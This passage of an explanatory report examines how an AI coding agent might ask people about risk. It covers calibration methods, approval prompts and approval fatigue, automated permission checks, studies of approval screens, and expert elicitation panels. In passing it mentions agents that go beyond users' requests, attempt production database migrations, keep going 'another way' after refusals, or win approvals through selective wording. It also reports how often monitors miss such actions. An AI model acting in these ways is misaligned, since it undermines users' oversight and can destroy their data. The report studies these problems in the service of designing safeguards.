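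Smaller conversions introduce less error. Participants in Mandel and colleagues' experiments were about 74% confident on average, and converting a bell-shaped 74% range to 80% this way loses only about 2 percentage points, so the formula explains little of their overconfidence. It also can't correct that overconfidence, because it assumes the stated confidence is accurate. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, doubts that any mathematical fix for narrow ranges will work consistently and has more hope for psychological methods.

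If the agent must fix a confidence level in advance, 90% may be a poor choice. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 50% ranges too wide and 70% ranges about right.

### Spreading probability over bins

With bins, people see every possible value and divide 100% among them, sometimes by placing chips worth 5% each. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, compared this with asking for 90% ranges directly. To get a 90% range from the bins, they started with the most likely bin and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%.

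| What people estimated | Participants | Truth inside ranges stated directly | Truth inside ranges from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when American presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

In the question about presidents, the ranges from bins were 36 years wide on average, instead of 18. Using bins did not centre the ranges any closer to the truth. Haran and colleagues argued that bins make people consider values they would otherwise overlook. People who had used bins also gave wider ranges when they later stated ranges directly.

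Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, proposed another explanation. People may feel that they ought to put something in most of the bins, even the ones they consider impossible, which would widen their ranges without changing what they believe. To test this, Hu and Simmons had people make a prediction, randomly assigned some of them to fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the prediction in the same way.

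In ten preregistered experiments, filling in bins usually made people more confident and never made them clearly less confident. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted teams' scores. Their predictions were within 5 points of the actual score 38% of the time, but on average they estimated a 61% chance of being that close. Fans who had filled in bins gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than those who had not. Dividing up the percentages seems to have reinforced what people already thought. Hu and Simmons did find that bins usually gave wider ranges, but they could not reproduce the effect on later ranges.

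These results don't rule out using bins, because an agent would use the percentages, not the engineer's feelings about them afterwards. But they suggest that the better calibration is partly a side effect of the layout. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins instead of ten used more of them, but their ranges were still narrower. The number of bins affects the answer, as with other lists of options, so people should fix the bins in advance, as they would the wording.

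Bins don't eliminate overconfidence either. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people to spread probability over possible values of quantities such as commuting times and house prices. People's answers were about as spread out as the real figures, which is too narrow for anyone unsure where the real distribution is centred. For example, an engineer who knows that the length of such migrations varies by 10 minutes either way, but not whether this one should take around 30 minutes or around 50, should spread her probability across both ranges. Soll and colleagues found that people realise they lack this knowledge but don't know how to allow for it.

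### Very small probabilities

People answering in whole percentages can't choose a value between 0% and 1%, so they can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 200,000. This doesn't matter for the migration, because both risks are far below the 6% action threshold. It would matter if losing the records cost $60 million, because the threshold would then be 0.01%.

Past cases are a good place to start, but it takes many cases without a loss to show that a risk is very small. Roughly, *n* cases without a loss rule out only risks above 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that a risk is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 migrations without a loss.

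An odds scale offers answers such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar proposal for AI risks, with bands that span orders of magnitude. Such scales let people express small probabilities, but may also encourage them to give smaller estimates. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found that clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the scale had more room for small probabilities. An agent should therefore use the same scale every time.

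The agent can also ask the person to compare the risk with one whose probability is known. Getting four heads in a row has a probability of 6.25%, very close to the action threshold, and getting ten in a row has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A person can quickly answer "Is losing the records more or less likely than getting four heads in a row?" But the comparison can anchor the person's estimate. In the 1978 study of causes of death, people who were told how many Americans died in car accidents gave higher estimates for other causes than people who were told the much smaller number for electrocution. Offering several comparisons, from common to rare, is safer.

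For the smallest risks, it may be easier to judge the stages that lead to the harm. Suppose the engineer gives these estimates:

- The script stops halfway: 5%.
- If it does, the automatic rollback fails: 10%.
- If both happen, the backup can't be restored: 4%.

The probability of losing records in this way is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. She could hardly have judged that number directly. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 114,155 years of continuous flight. Nobody has an intuition for such a number, so safety analysts calculate it from component failure rates.

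The word "if" is essential in these questions because the failures can share a cause. A full disk could stop the script and block the rollback, and it could also have ruined last night's backup. If the chance that the backup fails in those circumstances is really 40%, the overall risk is 1 in 500. Errors also multiply, so an engineer who underestimates each of the three probabilities by half gets an eighth of the right answer. The calculation covers only one route to the loss, so the agent has to add the probabilities of any others.

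### A few seconds or a scheduled interview

If an engineer has only a few seconds, the agent should ask her for one number, the probability of the exact event that its decision depends on, such as the migration taking more than 60 minutes. It should then compare her answer with the threshold. It may help to name both outcomes in the question. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people judged more accurately when the question did this, asking how likely something was to happen rather than not happen. If she answers 0% or 1% and the stakes are very high, the agent can follow up with an odds scale.

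The four-step question requires people to give four consistent numbers, and bins require several that add up to 100%. Haran and colleagues themselves consider bins too complex and slow for many everyday estimates, and recommend them when the consequences are large and there is enough time. An interview makes more sense for numbers that will be used in many decisions, such as how long migrations take or how often a restore fails. It leaves time to agree on definitions, look up past cases and work through the stages of a failure.

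For a single migration, a longer conversation is worth most when the engineer's quick answer is close to the 6% threshold.

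## Is an approval prompt a good way to ask about risk?

A coding agent that is about to run a migration will probably show an approval prompt rather than ask for a number in any format. An approval prompt is a message that lets the user allow or refuse the next action. The engineer might see the command that starts the migration and two buttons, "Allow" and "Deny".

### What a click can mean

Suppose she clicks "Allow" after weighing the costs as the agent would. Let *p* be her probability of losing the records, *L* what she thinks the loss would cost and *C* what she thinks waiting would cost. She allows the migration if *p* × *L* is less than *C*, so the agent learns only that *p* is below *C*/*L*, and it doesn't know *C* or *L*. If she shares the agent's figures, she puts the risk below 6%. If she needs the migration for a launch this afternoon and thinks a delay would cost $20,000, she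 puts it below 20%. If she thinks the loss would cost $1 million, she might click "Deny" even at a risk of 1%.

Or she may allow the migration without weighing anything, because she assumes the agent has checked the backup. Like a yes to "Is this migration risky?", her click combines probability, severity and permission in one answer.

An approval could still be useful evidence if people refused dangerous actions much more often than safe ones.

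### How often people refuse

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% over one week for Amazon's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and these figures alone don't show that people are careless.

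Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which has nothing to do with risk.

The test in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command is better evidence, because everyone saw something they should have refused. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

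Bayes' rule shows how little an approval from such a reviewer tells the agent. Let *r* be the agent's estimate of the risk before it asks, *m* the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows and *b* the share of safe actions that she allows. Then

risk after "Allow" = *r* × *m* / (*r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *b*).

Suppose the agent estimates the risk of the migration at 8%, its threshold for acting is 6%, and the engineer is as alert as the average tester. Then *m*, the chance that she approves a harmful migration, is 86.4%. Even if she never refuses a safe migration, her approval lowers the risk only to 7.0%, or to 7.6% if she has already answered 50 prompts. Both figures are above the threshold, so the agent should still wait even though it has her permission.

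The engineer would probably be more alert than the testers, who had none of their own code at stake and whose approvals never caused any damage. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The decline over a session is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

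Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. An action as bad as deleting rows from a production database counted as serious. The sessions involved people's own projects, but the comparison isn't an experiment, and users who approve by hand may do different work from those who use the automated check.

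The prevalence effect could explain the testers' misses, because each tester saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. But Anthropic didn't vary how common dangerous commands were, so its study can't separate the effect of rarity from haste, boredom or failure to understand the command.

### Approval fatigue and automated checks

People who answer many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Some switch the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way, as do 13.4% of sessions in the command-line version of Kiro.

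Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a language model to judge each action that could do real damage. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of these, and they stopped only 6 of the commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the Anthropic study, agreed that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands run.

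Auto mode has done worse on less obvious cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the check didn't monitor file edits.

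Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Migrating the customer database is such a change, and Anthropic's incident log includes agents that attempted migrations on a production database. So the engineer will probably still get an approval prompt, and its design matters.

An automated check could make her prompts more worthwhile. Kiro's new check approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and sends unclear cases to the user. During a week of use inside Amazon, it sent users only about 2% of the actions it reviewed. If dangerous actions are more common among that 2%, the prevalence effect suggests that people should miss a smaller share of the dangerous ones, but Giri and Raina don't report whether they did.

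### Rules that people set in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

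One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How people gave permission | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
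|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Case by case, after a model's review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked less than the second group, but that difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for the number of tests.

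People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision until the action came up. When the agent then asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 133 times out of 199. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

That 67% approval rate compares with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. Part of the gap may be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain why 60% of all unrequested actions went through in the group that set rules, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps people felt they had dealt with the danger when they set their rules, though Yan's data can't show this.

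People's earlier answers didn't predict their clicks well either. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they wanted the agent to do in some of the same situations. The agent asked 56 times for permission to do something the person had said it should never do, and people approved 24 of those requests. Yet participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

Not every approval was a mistake. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, and all 31 people who received that prompt under standing rules approved it. The participants had no real money or data at stake, so they may have been more permissive than they would be with their own accounts.

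The rule "ask before changing the production database" would only postpone the engineer's decision about the migration until the prompt appears. A rule such as "never run a migration unless someone has tested a backup in the past day" would settle some cases while she has time to think. Yan suggests such narrow rules because a broad "never" also blocks useful work. In the experiment, "never" rules stopped 11 actions that the user's task required.

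### What the screen shows

A prompt may also fail because it leaves out what the person needs to know. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent later asks for approval to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The file contains every row of the invoices, but the prompt shows only the recipient and the file name, so the user can't tell from it that the request breaks their instruction.

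Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on such cases. They assigned 20 volunteers to each screen, and each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. The last column of the table applies the formula above to a migration with an 8% risk, assuming the engineer performs like the volunteers.

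| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | An 8% risk after "Allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 5.0% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 4.0% |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 3.1% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 2.4% |

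The last screen showed the user's instructions word for word, then the exact action, then a single statement of what that action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. People could open the records behind the statement, but the screen didn't show whether the action broke the instructions.

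Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The share of forbidden requests that people approved fell by 22.5 points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the fourth screen reorganised the same facts. The second drop is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the fourth screen than with the log, but it didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen.

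The better screens also took about twice as long as the short description and made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests. An agent that showed the fullest screen for every command would probably tire its user.

The volunteers knew only what the screen showed about the systems, so extra facts might help the engineer less than they helped the volunteers. The volunteers also saw far more forbidden requests than anyone would at work. Even with the screen that showed the least, they refused 45% of these requests, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The prevalence effect could explain some of that difference, but the tasks and participants also differed. An approval at work would probably give the agent less information than the last column suggests.

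### What practitioners report

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit it. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they approved almost anything near a deadline.

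Attention also depends on the request. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A prompt about a production database might therefore get more attention than the fiftieth request to run a test. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command meant to be obviously dangerous, so people may overestimate how well they notice such requests.

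Someone who reads every word of an approval prompt may still not learn what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 31 of them, part of the cause was a prompt that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything. In 80 reports, the user had switched approval off. People choose which incidents to report, so these counts don't show how often either problem occurs.

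Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. If the engineer clicks "Deny" on the migration, she may want the agent to wait for the maintenance window, use a different script, or leave the database alone. Her click doesn't show which unless the prompt offers those options.

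### A better prompt for the migration

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. The studies above suggest what a prompt for the migration should contain:

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| The engineer's instructions, word for word | "Add the new address field. Keep all customer records." |
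| The exact action | Run the address migration on the production database now |
| The combined consequence | This rewrites every customer record while support staff are still editing them |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The last tested backup is from 2 a.m., so restoring it would lose later edits |
| What the agent couldn't check | Whether last night's backup finished |
| What a refusal covers | Wait for the maintenance window; try another method; don't change this database |

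Hossain and colleagues tested the first three together with a way to inspect the evidence, and their design also indicates when evidence is missing. The lines about undoing the action and about refusals come from what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues, and neither study tested them.

A summary of the consequences can also mislead. If the engineer reads that the backup works when it doesn't, she may approve the migration more confidently than she would have with no summary. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the facts therefore come from software that records what the agent does, never from the agent's own account. This would make it harder for an agent to win approvals through selective wording.

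Sometimes the agent can show a result instead of predicting it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and lets the agent undo its own mistakes before then. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user than ordinary prompts did, with the same success rate. For the migration, the agent could run the script on a copy of the database and report how many records went missing. The engineer would then need to judge only what the copy can't reproduce, such as edits that staff make while the script runs.

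### Would asking for a probability help?

None of these studies compared an approval prompt with a question about probability. The question would probably help because it names a specific harm, which a click on "Allow" doesn't require anyone to consider. It also separates the engineer's belief about the risk from her decision to allow the action, and over time her answers form a record that shows how far to trust them.

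But a person who has stopped reading prompts can type "1%" as thoughtlessly as she clicks "Allow", and if her answer never varies, it has no resolution. A tester who didn't notice the dangerous command would presumably have given it a low probability of harm too.

The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who asked volunteers how confident they were in their decisions and computed Brier scores. The average score improved from 0.210 with the barest screen to 0.143 with the best one, but most of that gain seems to reflect better decisions. People made the right decision 68.3% of the time with the barest screen and 80.8% with the best one. Someone who always stated those percentages as their confidence would have scored 0.217 and 0.155. People's actual scores were only about 0.01 better in both cases, which suggests that their confidence was a poor guide to which of their decisions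 were right. Confidence in a decision isn't the same as a probability of harm, but this result gives reason not to expect much from the number alone.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes other ways to keep reviewers thinking: people could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, agents could group related actions for review, and organisations could plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. Planted errors could show whether the engineer's low probabilities are informative, but the extra prompts would add to her fatigue.

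An agent that wants a probability should ask for it before asking for permission, because someone who has already clicked "Allow" may choose a low number to be consistent with that choice. The engineer could then answer "10%, and yes, you may run it", which would give the agent permission to run the migration but also show that it should probably postpone it.

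## How do formal expert panels collect risk judgments?

Many decisions depend on probabilities that nobody has the data to calculate. A company that has run 400 database migrations can count how many lost records. If it is about to move to a new kind of database, it has no such count, and its engineers' judgment may be the best evidence available. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) describes the same problem in ecology, where people often have to make decisions when data are missing or uninformative. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

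Asking several experts has two advantages over asking one. Their individual errors partly cancel out in an average, and one of them may know something the others don't. An ordinary meeting can undo both advantages. If the head of engineering speaks first and puts the risk at 2%, the others may anchor on that number or keep their doubts to themselves. Three well-known procedures, Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, therefore have experts answer privately first.

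### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It works in rounds:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and background material.
2. The experts answer privately and write down their reasons.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts privately revise their answers or leave them as they are.
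5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out, and then takes the average or the median.

Suppose five engineers put the risk of losing records at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 20%. The median is 4%, below the 6% action threshold. The engineer who said 20% explains that support staff edit records at night and the script would overwrite their edits. The others hadn't thought of this, and in the second round the answers are 5%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 15%. The median is now 9%, so the agent should wait. If the facilitator had shared only the numbers, the other four might have dismissed the 20% as a mistake.

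Answering privately keeps experts from anchoring on whoever speaks first. Anonymity keeps them from deferring to the most senior expert and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Sharing written reasons gives the panel more information and shows when two people have understood a question differently. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use, lists reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods.

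Delphi also has drawbacks. Experts may move towards the majority view just because it is the majority view, which makes their answers agree more without making them more accurate. They also can't question each other directly. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

### The Sheffield method

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet with a trained facilitator and agree on a single probability distribution. Suppose the company wants to know how long migrations to the new database will take. Each engineer reads a summary of the evidence, then privately writes down the shortest and longest plausible times. She gives these extremes first so that she doesn't anchor on a best guess. Next she writes down her median, the time she thinks a migration is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and her quartiles, which split each side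 of the median into two equally likely parts.

The facilitator fits a curve to each engineer's numbers and shows the curves side by side. The group discusses why they differ, then tries to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Imagining this observer lets the engineers agree on a distribution without giving up their own views, and discourages them from bargaining over the numbers. Finally, the facilitator fits a curve to the agreed numbers and reads out what it implies, for example a 10% chance that a migration takes more than 90 minutes. If that sounds wrong to the group, they adjust the numbers.

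The result is easy to use because the group produces a single distribution and can explain it. But the last step is an open discussion, so a confident speaker can still pull the group towards her own view. A skilled facilitator can reduce this influence but probably can't eliminate it.

### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines Delphi's private answers with a live discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the procedure, which has become the usual choice for AI risk models.

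| Step | What the experts do | Error it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Look into the question alone and give a first answer, often with the four-step question | Anchoring on other people's answers; overconfidence |
| Discuss | Compare the first answers and the evidence for them | Misread questions; facts that only one person knows |
| Estimate | Give a second answer in private | Giving in to the group |
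| Aggregate | Nothing, because the organisers combine the answers by formula | Bargaining, or a final number set by the loudest person |

The experts don't have to agree. If two engineers still estimate a risk at 2% and 15% after discussing it, the organisers keep both answers, and anyone who uses the result can see that the engineers disagree.

### Does revising an answer help?

People's answers can improve in the second round even if nobody has learned anything. If everyone moves halfway towards the group average, the average stays the same but the typical person's error shrinks. A fairer test is whether the group's combined answer improves.

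In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining people's judgments. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in 2, with 2 ties. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and worse in 1, with 2 ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so the benefit for experts may be larger or smaller.

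*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a remote study of the protocol in natural resource management. Combined judgments almost always outperformed those of individuals. The discussion and second round removed ambiguity from the wording and improved the judgments further.

A panel can't correct an error that all its members share. If none of the five engineers knows that the backup has failed, more rounds won't reveal it.

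### Panels for AI risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses expert panels to turn AI benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do, into estimates of harm. It first breaks a risk scenario into factors, such as how many people attempt something harmful, how likely each stage of an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Researchers make a baseline estimate of each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical data. They then rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, choose about five and ask experts a question of this form: "If this is the hardest task an AI model can do, what is the value of this factor when people have full access to the model?"

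A model "can do" a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time on that task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. Once a panel has answered for all five tasks, the researchers can use any model's score to find an estimate for each factor.

A company could do the same for migrations by asking its engineers how likely an agent would be to lose records if a certain database task were the hardest it could complete. The engineers would have to guess the agent's general ability from one task, then guess how an agent with that ability would perform on a live system. The method's designers encourage experts to think about an agent's broader abilities, so two experts may picture quite different agents when they answer.

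The designers prepare their experts with background data, simple calibration exercises and carefully worded questions. They also tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes in the baseline by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting arguments. He objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

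### Nine experts and one scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to nine scenarios but used a human panel only for the ransomware scenario. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts answered the questions in their own time, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. Each round involved up to 50 estimates, and each estimate required four numbers, so an expert could have to supply up to 400 numbers in total.

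The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. This may reflect real uncertainty about what very capable AI would change, but probability estimates also can't differ as widely, because they can't go above 100%.

Nobody knows the true values, so the researchers couldn't measure calibration. Instead, they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when her best guess was further from the group's average, as someone who took her colleagues' disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because an expert who disagrees with everyone and is sure of herself may be right.

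Two experts gave answers that looked like plain mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the stated baseline, although the question was about how much AI would help. The other gave the same answer for all five benchmark tasks on one factor, as if the AI's capability made no difference. Either expert may have meant it, since a new tool can get in its user's way and some factors may not depend on AI. But experts working through dozens of similar questions may also stop reading the details. Software could flag such answers for the expert to confirm.

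The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts gave ranges for average values, so the method probably underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead asked many experts a few broad questions. Its Delphi study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw histograms of everyone's ratings and read each other's anonymous reasons.

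The study covered 24 kinds of risk from AI. Participants judged severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks:

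| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of at least 10%. With mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

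Saeri and colleagues say that these averages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Several things suggest the averages are too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each of them rated the risks they specialise in. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did.

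The answer format may also have raised the numbers. Someone who knows nothing and splits her points evenly over five levels gives 20% to catastrophe. In Fox and Rottenstreich's model of the pull toward an even split, an expert who believes the probability is 1% but gives equal weight to her belief and to an even split would answer 4.8%. An average is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the average is 5.9%.

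"Catastrophic" may be less extreme than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues raised its financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert could give a fairly high probability to $100 billion in losses from fraud, for instance, without expecting mass deaths.

The difference between the scenarios is even harder to interpret because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions short, so each expert had to imagine what pragmatic mitigations would include. The question would fail the clairvoyant test, since even someone who knew the future would have to ask which policies to assume. The drop from 21.5% to 12% shows that experts think some realistic measures would help a lot, but it isn't an estimate of what any particular law would achieve.

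The estimates can be partly checked in September 2030. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories have at least a 10% probability of a catastrophe by then and the other six have at least 5%, so about two or more categories should see one. This holds even if the risks are linked, although one event could count in several categories. If no catastrophe occurs, that would suggest the estimates were too high, but it wouldn't prove it, because linked risks may well all fail to happen together and governments may have done more than business as usual.

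The study is better evidence about where experts agree. They largely agreed that AI users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear the most responsibility. Their agreement about responsibility is not a risk judgment, because responsibility is partly a question of values.

### Language models as panelists

The ransomware panel took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used language models for the other eight scenarios. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, each with a different description, and first tested this on the scenario the human panel had already judged. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors together, the human panel's estimate of how much AI raises the total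 risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help less, which contradicts the question's definition of capability.

Lorenz and Fritz tested model panelists on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate and had a panel of five personas estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents was off by 12 to 20. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels' estimates had little or no useful relationship to the true rates. The estimates therefore apparently relied on the models' prior information about each agent, as a good expert's would.

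Unlike benchmark scores, most numbers in a risk model can't be looked up, so Lorenz and Fritz compared model panels' estimates of them with those of human panels. In an earlier study, two human panels had answered the same questions about AI and malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of one of them. That is close, but because the human panels disagreed so much, closeness to one of them is weak evidence that the model panel's estimates are accurate.

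One comparison by Lorenz and Fritz shows how a model panel can help people write better questions. When asked about the size of ransom payments in the ransomware scenario, the model panels answered below the baseline. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the amount paid is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five panelists in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6% of the human median. The human expert who answered three times below a baseline may have made the same mistake, if that answer was about ransoms. A company could test its questions on a language model this way before taking up its engineers' time.

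However, five personas are not five independent experts. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Agreement among personas in the final round is therefore almost no evidence that they are right, and a company that wants a second opinion from AI would do better to use a different model.

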